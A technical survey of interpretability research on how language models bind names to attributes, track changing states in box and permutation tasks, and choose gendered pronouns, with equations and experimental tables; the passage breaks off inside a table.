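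$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f_E$ and $f_A$ represent the content of the entity and the attribute, such as "Alice" and "France", and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the two vectors that make up binding ID $k$. To answer a question about Bob, the model searches for the attribute with the same binding ID as Bob.

If this is right, an activation contains only its own content and an ID, a property Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability. To test it, they replaced the activations at "France", in every layer, with those at the first country of another prompt, and held the activations for the rest of the context at their original values. If the new country is Italy, the model should place Alice in Rome and leave Bob in Bangkok, even though the other prompt paired Italy with someone else. The model's answers changed as predicted, both when they swapped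 countries and when they swapped people.

The hypothesis also predicts that the model finds an attribute by its ID and not by its position in the text, a property called position independence. LLaMA adds position information inside each attention layer, so researchers can change an activation's apparent position without changing the activation. Swapping the apparent positions of Alice and Bob made almost no difference to the answers. Swapping those of the countries had a small effect, because the model is slightly more likely to choose the later attribute, regardless of whose it is. The test doesn't rule out an ID that records order, such as "first pair", because the model computed the activations in their original order before the researchers changed their apparent positions.

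The most direct test swaps the IDs and leaves the content alone. Researchers can't observe $b_A(0)$ or $b_A(1)$ separately, but they can estimate the difference. Averaged over many prompts, the activation at the second country minus the activation at the first leaves

$$\Delta_A = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$$

because the countries themselves average out. Adding this to France and subtracting it from Thailand gives

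$$f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(0) + \Delta_A = f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(1)$$

$$f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(1) - \Delta_A = f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(0)$$

France now has the same ID as Bob, so the model should answer "Paris" when asked about Bob and "Bangkok" when asked about Alice. Swapping the people's IDs should have the same effect, and swapping both should restore the original answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that match the original text, corrected for the model's preference for later attributes.

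| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Countries' IDs swapped | 0 | 3 |
| People's IDs swapped | 0 | 1 |
| Both swapped | 97 | 99 |
| Both changed by random vectors of the same size | 97 | 100 |

This is strong evidence for the additive formula in prompts with two pairs. The IDs also seem fairly general. With three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between the IDs with difference vectors estimated on other tasks. Accuracy on the capitals task was 88 per cent with its own vectors, 80 per cent with vectors from sentences about favourite foods and 71 per cent with vectors from coloured shapes. Guessing would give 33 per cent. Vectors from prompts of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" gave 87 per cent, so an ID doesn't just mark words that share a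 clause.

Models use a different mechanism for some tasks. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions, a multiple-choice prompt that listed "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before a film review. They then took a prompt with the two letters exchanged and copied in its activations, only at the last part of each option's text and the space after it. This almost completely switched the model's answers. If the model relied on IDs, the swap should have changed nothing, because both prompts list the same options in the same order and each option should have the same ID in both. The model must have stored the letter itself at the option, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

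### Fetching content with a pointer

Binding IDs describe what the model stores with each word. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how the model uses this information later, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The prompts are short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question about what one character believes a container holds.

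In a lookback, the model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, goes to an earlier token, where it sits beside content that may be useful later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head at the later token turns the pointer into a query vector and the address into a key vector. Because the two match, the head attends to the earlier token and retrieves the content. This suits a model that processes text from left to right, since it can store the parts of a story under an address before the question appears.

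In these stories the reference information is an ordering ID, which records whether a character, container or drink came first or second. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model performs two lookbacks:

1. The ordering IDs of "Carla" and "cup" serve as pointers. They match the address at "coffee", and the model fetches the drink's own ordering ID, "second drink".
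2. "Second drink" then serves as a pointer. It matches the address at "coffee" again, and this time the model fetches the word.

To test this, Prakash and colleagues wrote a counterfactual story that reversed the order of the characters and containers and changed the drinks, so that Carla comes first and has tea. They copied the activation at the last token of the prompt from this story into the original run, one layer at a time. If the activation contained the answer, the model should switch from "coffee" to "tea". If it contained the pointer "first drink", the model should look up the first drink of the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories. Copying the activation in layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", and copying it after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 test cases. The "beer" answers are hard to explain unless the model holds a pointer at that stage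 and looks up the word afterwards.

A further experiment shows that the pointer and the address have to match. Some stories state whether one character can see the other's actions. Prakash and colleagues patched in activations from a version where the character can see them, which should change the answer from "unknown" to a drink. Patching the sentence about seeing worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those layers, neither patch worked alone, but the two together did. This would be expected if one set of tokens holds the address and the other holds the pointer, since changing only one breaks the match. However, the stories have only two characters, which is too few to determine exactly what the model fetches in this case.

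### Position, word and direct pointer

With two pairs, each pair is either the first or the last. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 and found that order alone no longer explains how models retrieve the answer. They distinguish three mechanisms. After "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", a model could answer "What does Tim love?" in any of these ways:

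- The positional mechanism determines that Tim is in the fourth group and retrieves the drink or food from the fourth group.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the item whose activation contains "Tim".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to "tea", which the model has obtained at an earlier step.

The reflexive mechanism can answer some questions that the lexical one can't. To answer "Who loves tea?" lexically, the model would need to find "tea" in the activation at "Tim". But a token can't attend to later tokens, so the activation at "Tim" can't contain a word that comes after it. In the reflexive mechanism, the word "tea" in the list can hold a pointer back to "Tim". The word "tea" in the question copies this pointer, and the last token uses it to find the name.

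All three mechanisms give the same answer in an ordinary prompt. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a counterfactual prompt: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They took the activation at this prompt's last token, in the last layer before the model retrieves the word, and copied it into the run that asks about Tim.

| What the copied activation contains | Answer in the original list |
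|---|---|
| Position: "second group" | jam |
| The word in the question: "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that matters | tea |

With 20 groups, Gemma-2-2b-it followed position almost exclusively when position pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers. Many other answers came from groups near the indicated one, so the model still tracks position roughly there. The remaining answers followed the word or the direct pointer. The direct pointer dominated when the answer came first in its group, as in "Who loves tea?", and the word dominated when the answer came last.

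Gur-Arieh and colleagues had to rule out that the "direct pointer" is simply the answer. They changed the counterfactual prompt so that its answer was "cod", which doesn't occur in the original list. Copying the activation at the same layer as before did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. So the activation at the earlier layer held a pointer that the model still had to use to look up the answer.

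The positional mechanism gets worse as the list grows, mainly because there are more groups rather than because the prompt is longer. When the researchers padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-group list, the results stayed close to those without padding. They found the same pattern in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and in two of these models across all ten tasks they designed.

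### How well the combination predicts answers

To measure how much each mechanism contributes, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula for the score of each group $i$ in the list:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

$i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the numbers of the groups that position, word and direct pointer indicate. The word and the pointer each raise the score of exactly one group. Position raises the scores of several neighbouring groups, following a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on where in the list it is centred. Position has less influence in the middle of the list because the curve is wider there. A bell curve with $\sigma = 1$ has a height of 0.40 at its centre, and one with $\sigma = 4$ has a height of 0.10, so the same positional weight adds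 a quarter as much to the correct group's score.

They fitted the weights to Gemma-2-2b-it's answers after swaps, then tested the formula on combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ held out of the fit. The table gives the similarity between the predicted and actual distributions over the groups, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

| Prediction | Answer first in its group | In the middle | Last |
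|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the word | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the direct pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| All three, with position exact | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| All groups equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The combined formula fits very well, and leaving out the word or the pointer reduces the fit most in the cases expected from the swaps. But the scores describe averages over many prompts, so 0.95 doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95 per cent of individual answers. The poor result for exact position is also weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the test consists of prompts in which the mechanisms disagree, and a prediction of a single group scores badly whenever the model spreads its answers. The combined formula also leaves out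 an interaction that the researchers observed, in which the word gains influence and position loses it when the two indicate neighbouring groups.

These results are consistent with the work on binding IDs and lookbacks. Feng and Steinhardt mostly used two or three pairs and Prakash and colleagues used two, few enough for position to be reliable. The multiple-choice exception also seems less strange, since a letter stored at its option is close to what the lexical mechanism requires.

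### Order and identity inside an attention head

A lookback needs an attention head whose queries and key vectors match. Solinsky and Pakhomov's sparse autoencoder had not revealed what a head matches on in number agreement. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, had more success with binding by choosing the feature in advance. They collected query and key vectors in two conditions, one where the feature matches (+) and one where it doesn't (−), and computed

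$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid +] - \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid -]$$

Suppose queries and key vectors have two coordinates. The first is 1 for the first group in a list and −1 for the second, and the other varies independently around zero. If the groups match, the first coordinates multiply to 1, and if they don't, to −1. All other products average to zero, so

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

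The only non-zero entry shows that the head compares order along the first coordinate. In a real head the relevant directions don't line up with the coordinates, and a standard matrix decomposition finds them.

Lee and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with lists of nine objects in nine boxes, followed by a question such as "Which box is the jam in?" They selected nine heads that attended to the right box at least 30 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. They isolated order by comparing boxes in the same place in the list as the object with boxes in other places, and isolated the lexical mechanism by changing which object the question asked about. Order usually took up two or three dimensions and object identity nine or ten.

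They then swapped these parts of the key vectors between the right box and another box. Swapping either part moved some of the head's attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. This locates two of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' mechanisms inside single heads, although the experiment measured attention, not the model's final answer.

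Part of the heads' attention scores remained unexplained, so the heads probably match on other features too. The method also can't find features that researchers haven't thought to look for. In small networks that Lee and colleagues trained to test it, the method recovered each feature's dimensions correctly when the head had enough dimensions for all the features, but it didn't separate the features cleanly when they had to share dimensions.

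### How binding mechanisms emerge

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked whether such mechanisms come from the transformer's architecture or from its training data. They trained networks from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". The actual tokens were arbitrary, and the networks could not memorise the pairings because they changed from sequence to sequence.

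Their ID-swap test resembles Feng and Steinhardt's but acts on the question. They averaged the activations at the last token over sequences that ask about the first entity, did the same for the second entity, and replaced one average with the other:

$$h' = h - \mu_{\text{first}} + \mu_{\text{second}}$$

If the network then gives the other entity's attribute, the swap counts as a flip. The averages were computed from half of the entities and the swap was tested on the other half, so the vectors could not work by encoding the identities of the test entities.

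The flip rate was 100 per cent with a large vocabulary but 23 per cent with only five tokens. It also fell to 44 per cent when each token had always served as an entity or always as an attribute during training. In these bias experiments, Li and Webb measured flips on sequences with the roles reversed, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar sequences rather than a different mechanism.

Their other task shows more clearly that a network can perform well without the mechanism. The prompt gives an example of a pattern, such as "k p k" or "k p p", and the network has to complete "m r" with "m" or "r" to follow the same pattern. With 100 tokens and two patterns, a transformer solved the task, but exchanging the vectors for the two patterns flipped only 5 per cent of its answers. With ten patterns, the exchange flipped 95 per cent. Networks trained on small vocabularies eventually developed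 the mechanism, but long after they had learned to answer correctly.

Li and Webb conclude that data diversity matters and architecture does not. On the binding task, a plain multilayer perceptron without attention also had a flip rate of 100 per cent. But each sequence has five tokens in fixed roles, so an ID only has to distinguish the second token from the fourth. A perceptron with a fixed number of inputs can do this, so the result is weak evidence about binding in text of varying length. Network size also mattered. On the pattern task with 50 tokens, a two-layer transformer had a flip rate of 96 per cent by the time it had learned to answer, and a twelve-layer one had a rate of 0 per cent.

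### Hand-built prompts and ordinary text

Researchers can separate the three mechanisms only because they choose who loves what and in which order. Such pairs of prompts seldom occur in ordinary text. The swaps therefore show which information is available to a model and which determines its answer when the mechanisms conflict. They don't show how often a model needs each mechanism to process a novel or an email, where position, word and pointer normally agree. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with one of the other mechanisms, Gemma consistently gave the answer both indicated.

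Some of the results hold in more natural prompts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues randomly worded each group in one of twelve ways, such as "was left in box" or "ended up in box", and got the same pattern. They also inserted filler such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. The pattern held with smaller amounts of filler, but at about 10,000 tokens the lexical mechanism had weakened, and the positional signal had almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest that this may be why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts. The filler deliberately mentions no people or objects, so it tests the effect of length but not of competing information.

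Other results depend on features of the prompts that ordinary text often lacks. Most names and attributes in the prompts are single tokens. When Feng and Steinhardt used one-sentence biographies as attributes, replacing the first token of a biography did not replace the attribute, because the information was spread over many tokens. Prakash and colleagues analysed only stories that the model had handled correctly, so their account covers successful retrieval but not errors. A circuit found with one kind of prompt may also be incomplete for another. In Wang and colleagues' prompts with two repeated names, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a behaviour that their original analysis doesn't cover.

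The prompts also leave out changing attributes and pronouns, both of which are common in stories. Each attribute stays with its entity throughout the prompt, whereas in a story Carla might drink the coffee and refill the cup. The questions identify people by name or by what belongs to them, but in a story Carla would often be "she".

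## Probing and patching after a change: how models update entities

Binding IDs and lookbacks explain how a model finds an attribute that stays the same throughout a text. To study attributes that change, researchers mostly use a box task that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced in 2023. A short version is "The peach is in Box 1, the jar is in Box 2. Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2. Box 1 contains the". The right answer is the peach and the watch.

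A model could solve this in two ways. It could keep a record of what every box contains and update it after each sentence. Its activations would then encode, before any question, that Box 1 holds two objects and Box 2 is empty. Or it could wait until the last words name Box 1, then gather the information about that box from the earlier sentences. In the second case, the model may never represent the contents of all the boxes at once.

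### Looking for the whole picture

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for such a picture in CodeLlama-13B, a Llama model with extra training on code, and in Llama-3.1-70B. Their texts have seven boxes with up to three objects each, drawn from a list of 100, and up to 12 operations that put, remove or move objects. They trained three sets of linear probes on the residual stream at the final "the":

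- Global probes, one per object, choose which of the seven boxes the object is in, or answer that it is in none.
- Local probes determine whether the object is in the box that the question names.
- Mention probes determine whether the object occurs in the text at all.

Most of the 100 objects don't occur in a given text, and a probe can get these right by always answering "absent". Tang and colleagues therefore also scored the probes on mentioned objects only. In CodeLlama, the global probes stayed below 0.3 in every layer (guessing would give about 0.12), while the local probes reached nearly 0.9. The mention probes also did well. A linear probe can thus read from the vector which objects were mentioned and which are in the queried box, but little about the other boxes.

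The local score looks better than it is. If every box holds the same number of objects, a probe that always answers "no" is right six times out of seven. Recall (the share of objects in the box that the probe finds) and precision (the share of its "yes" answers that are right) are more informative. Tang and colleagues report both for CodeLlama, along with results for probes that read the activations at a box number instead:

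| Where the probe reads | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in each operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |

Accuracy is almost the same in the first and last rows, but precision is more than four times as high in the last. The contents of a box become readable only at the very end. Tang and colleagues also tried the full stop after the last operation, where a running record of the boxes' contents should be complete, but "the" gave better results.

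Probing results from Tang and colleagues suggest that the model combines the operations in parallel at the final word, rather than applying them one at a time in successive layers. If it applied them one at a time, the original contents of the box would be easiest to read in early layers, and the contents after each operation in later ones. Tang and colleagues trained probes for every earlier state of the queried box. The probes could read these states in about the same layers as the final one, but less accurately. Some success is expected because one operation leaves most of a box's contents unchanged.

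One weakness is that the models did poorly on these prompts. After a single operation on a box that was not empty, CodeLlama listed its exact contents only 12.6 per cent of the time. Llama-3.1-70B scored 28.8 per cent with empty boxes included, but 91.3 per cent when the prompt contained two worked examples. The layer test partly addresses this weakness because it used only texts that the model had answered correctly. But Tang and colleagues ran the global probes without worked examples, so they have not ruled out that the larger model represents the boxes more fully when it has those examples and succeeds at the task.

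### Adding an object

Tang and colleagues used path patching to trace how CodeLlama finds an object that a "put" sentence has added. They found four groups of attention heads, which act in this order for "Put the watch into Box 1":

1. Group D acts at the "1" in this sentence, in early layers. It attends to the phrase and collects the position of the object.
2. Group C acts at the "1" in the question. It attends to the earlier "1" and copies the position.
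3. Group B acts at the final "the". It attends to the "1" in the question and passes the position on.
4. Group A, in later layers, uses the position to attend to "watch" and raises its logit.

This closely resembles the lookback mechanism, and the model finds objects from the opening description in the same way. The two circuits share many heads in groups A and B but few in C and D. To test whether different heads perform the same function, Tang and colleagues replaced one group at a time with its counterpart from the other circuit. Group D worked best as a replacement, although the two circuits share hardly any heads in that group. The circuits also transmit positions in nearly the same subspace. CodeLlama therefore seems to process a "put" sentence much like another line of the description.

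The circuit explains only the first object in the answer. In these texts, CodeLlama got that object right 91 per cent of the time but gave the complete answer only 19 per cent. It often listed either the original objects or the added ones, but rarely both.

### A tag that removes an object everywhere

Removal is harder to trace because the correct output leaves a word out. Tang and colleagues first compared texts with and without a sentence such as "Remove the apple from Box 0". Adding the sentence raised the logits of most objects in the text, but it raised the logit of "apple" less, making "apple" less likely relative to the others. The same effect occurred, more weakly, when the question was about a different box from the one holding the apple.

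They then trained 700 probes, one for each pair of object and box, to tell whether the object had never been in the box, was in it, or had been removed. In the "remove" sentence, the probes detected the removal at both the object's name and the box number, most accurately at the number. To find out which position the model uses, the researchers erased the probe's directions at one position in one layer, much as in amnesic probing. Erasing them at the object's name in an early layer made CodeLlama list the removed object along with the others in the box, while erasing them at the box number had no effect.

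The model's signal, which Tang and colleagues call a remove tag, is therefore attached to the object and not to its place in a particular box. For "put" sentences, by contrast, erasing the corresponding signal at the box number removed the added object from the answer. A "move" works like a removal followed by an addition. The problem doesn't show up in the original task because each object occurs in only one box, so deleting it everywhere gives the right answer.

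Tang and colleagues predicted three kinds of text in which a global tag should cause mistakes, and wrote 300 examples of each:

- An operation removes the hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3. The question is about Box 3.
- Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and an operation removes the one in Box 0. The question is about Box 3.
- One operation removes the peach from Box 1, and the next puts it into Box 0. The question is about Box 0.

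The table shows how often the object was wrongly missing from the answer, and how often it reappeared when the researchers erased the tag in the single layer where that worked best.

| Text | Missing, CodeLlama-13B | Missing, Llama-3.1-70B | Restored, CodeLlama-13B | Restored, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat removed from the wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two pills | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
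| Peach put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The two pills are the cleanest test. The first kind of text contains an impossible instruction, and a reader might take "Box 0" for a slip and remove the hat anyway. The text with the pills doesn't have this problem, and erasing the tag brings back the missing pill in nearly three quarters of cases, which is good evidence that the tag caused the error. The third prediction failed for Llama-3.1-70B, which almost always listed the peach. It left the peach out of only about three of the 300 texts (1 per cent), so its repair rate of 50 per cent means little. CodeLlama's repair rate on the peach is low, probably because the model also has to register that "put" came after "remove", and erasing the tag doesn't help with that.

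The tag probably doesn't come from training on code, because Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B also lowered the ranking of objects that had been removed from other boxes. How the tag lowers the object's ranking at the end of the text is still unknown. Tang and colleagues looked for a position-based signal like the one for "put", but patching the whole "remove" sentence produced the predicted answer only about 15 per cent of the time.

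### Swapping two boxes

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied an operation that doesn't name the objects it affects. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. After "Swap the items of Box S and Box R", the prompt asks what Box R contains. A model with a running picture would now have the sock in Box R. Oh and Demberg propose that the model instead keeps the original pairs and redirects the search when the question comes. If each box and its object share a binding ID $k$, a swap of pairs $i$ and $j$ changes which ID the model looks up:

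$$\rho(i) = j, \qquad \rho(j) = i, \qquad \rho(k) = k \ \text{ for every other pair}$$

Box R has ID 0, and the swap turns 0 into 1. The model then retrieves the object originally stored with ID 1, the sock.

Activation patching results in Gemma-2 9B fit this proposal. Information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the end of the prompt, without passing through Box R, while information about the boxes went through the swap sentence. Oh and Demberg also patched the full stop after that sentence, using activations from a prompt with a different arrangement. If the model stored the updated arrangement there, the patch should have changed the answers for all three boxes, but it mainly affected the box in the original question. Patching the colon after "Answer" had a stronger effect for every box. This result is less informative because the model produces its answer at the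 colon, so a patch there should work under either hypothesis.

With path patching, they then found a circuit of attention heads with five roles, adapted from earlier work on boxes without changes:

| Group | Role | Heads in Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| E, binding anchor | Writes which box is which into the residual stream | 0 |
| D, swap position transmitter | Carries this along the swap sentence | 1 |
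| C, position updater | Attends to the box whose object now counts | 9 |
| B, dereferencer | Reads the updated ID and passes it on | 17 |
| A, answer retriever | Attends to the object and raises its logit | 11 |

Group E is empty because its heads made too little difference to keep. Oh and Demberg suggest that the information is already in the residual stream by then. When all but the remaining 38 of its 672 heads were held at their averages, the model chose the right object 89 per cent of the time. The full model scored 100 per cent, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34 per cent, about what guessing among three objects would give. The right object's average lead over its competitors also fell, from 8.87 logits in the full model to 2.76 in the 38-head circuit.

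To test whether group B holds a pointer, Oh and Demberg copied only its attention pattern at the colon from a second prompt, where the boxes were reordered so that the answer was the first object listed. The first object in the original prompt is the rabbit, and the copied pattern raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79. In a control, the second prompt had the same order but different objects, and the logit of its answer, "egg", rose by only 0.26. The control is easy to pass, since an attention pattern only determines which positions a head attends to and "egg" does not occur in the original prompt, so the evidence that group B selects a place in the list comes from the shift towards "rabbit".

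The four models Oh and Demberg tested differ in how the heads match IDs. They shifted the query at the colon from one ID to another, shifted the key vectors at the boxes and objects, or did both. If the head compares the query with the keys, either shift alone should redirect attention, and both together should cancel out. The table gives the change in the logarithm of the ratio of attention on the other pair to attention on the original pair. A value of 2.66 means the ratio became about 14 times as large.

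| Shift | Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-3 12B | Llama-3.2 3B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 2.66 | 0.26 | −0.46 | 0.18 |
| Key vectors | 2.08 | 0.29 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Both | −0.12 | −0.04 | 1.69 | 0.98 |
| Random direction | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.10 | 0.17 |

The results for Gemma-2 9B match the prediction, and Gemma-3 12B shows the same pattern very faintly. In the Llama models, only shifting the key vectors works, and adding the query shift does not cancel the effect. Oh and Demberg conclude that Llama carries the binding information mainly in the key vectors. But a key vector affects attention only through its dot product with the query, so Llama's queries must contain a component that responds to the ID. The average difference between queries may be a poor estimate of that component.

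### Why models trained on permutations differ

Some small transformers build up a changing state across their layers. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models, mostly Pythia-160M, on sequences of up to 100 permutations. Each permutation rearranges three or five objects, and the model must output the new order after each one.

Even these models don't work through the sequence one permutation at a time, which would take about one layer per permutation. Li and colleagues looked for this method and found no sign of it. Instead, the models combine neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combine the pairs, using the fact that

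$$a_0 a_1 a_2 a_3 = (a_0 a_1)(a_2 a_3)$$

After layer $\ell$, each position can hold the combined effect of the last $2^\ell$ permutations, so seven layers are enough for 128. Probes and patching both showed this doubling from layer to layer. Some models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then computed the exact order.

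Tang and colleagues suspect that their models differ because the box task names the objects. In their texts, the last sentence that mentions an object always determines where it is. If that sentence is "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", the apple is in Box 1, whatever happened before, so a model can answer by finding that sentence. A permutation doesn't name the object that ends up in first place, and the result depends on every step. Li and colleagues' models also had to output the state after every step, whereas the box task requires an answer only at the end.

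Oh and Demberg's task lies in between, because the swap doesn't name the objects, but one redirected lookup is enough to answer the question. They got similar patching results with five boxes and a second, irrelevant swap. They did not test whether the redirection can be repeated, which would require a chain of swaps that all affect the queried box.

### What a failed probe can prove

Some of the evidence against a running picture comes from global probes that failed, but a probe can fail because it was trained to predict the wrong variable. The best-known example involves a small GPT model trained on moves in the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that non-linear probes could predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, but linear probes did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence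 Models* (2023) relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player to move, and linear probes then succeeded by layer 4. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single direction can represent black throughout the game.

Tang and colleagues' global probes could similarly miss a representation of the boxes if the model organised it by something other than the box number. They could also miss one that is non-linear, as some information about syntax seems to be, or spread over several words. The global probes rule out only a summary in a single vector from which a linear probe can read the box of every object.

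A more powerful decoder doesn't settle whether a model tracks changes either. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, used simple stories in which people carry objects between rooms. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the end of each sentence identified an object's location 42 per cent of the time. A second decoder first predicted where each person was and who held each object, carried these predictions from sentence to sentence, and then applied the rule that a held object is wherever its holder is. It scored 98.1 per cent, but it scored 98.5 per cent when Liu gave it only the input embeddings of each sentence, which contain no information from earlier sentences. The decoder can do the tracking itself, so its success is almost no evidence that Qwen does.

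For this reason, the interventions and the predicted errors are stronger evidence than the failed probes. If a model updated a representation of each box, removing the pill from Box 0 should not make it omit the pill in Box 3. CodeLlama makes this error in more than half of cases and usually answers correctly once the tag is removed, which is hard to explain unless it answers from tagged words in the text.

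### Larger models and written reasoning

Larger models track entities better, but that doesn't show how they do it. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, replaced the boxes with short stories about people moving objects between places. Accuracy at choosing an object's final location rose from 53.5 per cent in Pythia-70m to 89.6 per cent in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, and models reached human level at 410 million parameters. People scored 79.3 per cent under time pressure. Two models with about 70 billion parameters were almost perfect regardless of the number of objects and places in the story. By contrast, Kim and Schuster had found that models trained only on text failed the box task even with 175 billion parameters. Results from one format may therefore not carry over to another, even for the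 same model.

Frontier models still track some kinds of change much less reliably than others. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on long lists of changes to variables. All four did well when each change replaced a value with a new one, such as "x = 4" followed later by "x = 2". When a change depended on the current value, as in "x = x + 5", or swapped two variables, their performance fell to chance level on inputs of between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. A model can handle the first kind of change by finding the last assignment, but the other kinds require it to combine many steps. The results are consistent with models tending to look values up, although the benchmark measures only their answers, not what happens inside them.

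Models that reason in writing can also work out the state in text. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave Qwen3-8B a task in which it had to move files without touching locked ones. Occasional messages announced that a file's lock had been toggled but did not give the new setting, so the model could not tell from the last mention of a file whether it was locked. Without written reasoning, 22.8 per cent of the model's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. With reasoning before each action, between 1.4 and 2.3 per cent did.

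Qwen3-8B made fewer mistakes when it reasoned again after a change than when it had only its earlier notes. In 75 cases, it had correctly noted that a file was unlocked before a later toggle locked it. It still moved the file in 31 of those cases without new reasoning and in 21 with it. When Mouseli and Moayedi inserted reasoning written for a history with one lock set differently, the model acted on the inserted text even where its own history contradicted it. Part of such a model's updated information is in the text it has written, so a probe at the last word of the original text would miss it.

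## Isolating competing mechanisms: how a model chooses a pronoun

To refer back to a person named Carla, a model has to choose between "she", "he" and "they". It could reuse a pronoun the text has already used for Carla, or repeat the most recent pronoun, whoever that referred to. It could also use a noun that describes Carla, such as "sister", which specifies her gender, or "nurse", which only suggests "she" by stereotype. In most texts these cues all favor the same pronoun, so researchers write texts in which the cues conflict.

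### Early circuits for gender

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied how gender stereotypes affect a model's choice of pronoun. In their worked example, the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4 per cent and "he" 3.1 per cent after "The nurse said that". After "The man said that", it gave "he" 31.5 per cent and "she" 2.4 per cent. Replacing "nurse" with "man" therefore raised the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.14 to 13.1, a total effect of 92.6 on the scale that Finlayson and colleagues later used for agreement. Patching single neurons and attention heads in GPT-2 showed that much of the effect passed through a small part of the network. Larger models had larger effects.

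Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes both the gender and how the word conveys it, because "man" is male by definition and "nurse" is only typically female. A component that carries the difference could be responding to either change. The experiment therefore finds components that influence the pronoun but doesn't show that they are specific to bias.

In *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small*, Mathwin, Corlouer and colleagues (2023) used names to study how the model chooses a pronoun. The model had to complete tag questions such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". According to Dunefsky and Cohan (2024), the study used an automated circuit search to trace how information flows between the model's components.

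### Reversing "he" and "she" in GPT-2 Small

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used the same task to look inside single heads. They applied singular value decomposition, which splits a head's combined value and output matrix into separate channels. Each channel $k$ has an input direction $u_k$, an output direction $v_k$ and a strength $\sigma_k$, and the head writes

$$\text{output} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(\nu \cdot u_k)\,v_k$$

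where $\nu$ is the attention-weighted average of the vectors the head reads. The output direction is fixed by the weights, so the researchers could list the tokens that each channel promotes. The text affects only the number $\nu \cdot u_k$, the channel's activation.

| Channel in | Tokens it promotes | Strength | Activation, masculine prompts | Activation, feminine prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
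| Layer 9, head 7 | he, his, himself | 8.87 | 0.115 | −0.453 |
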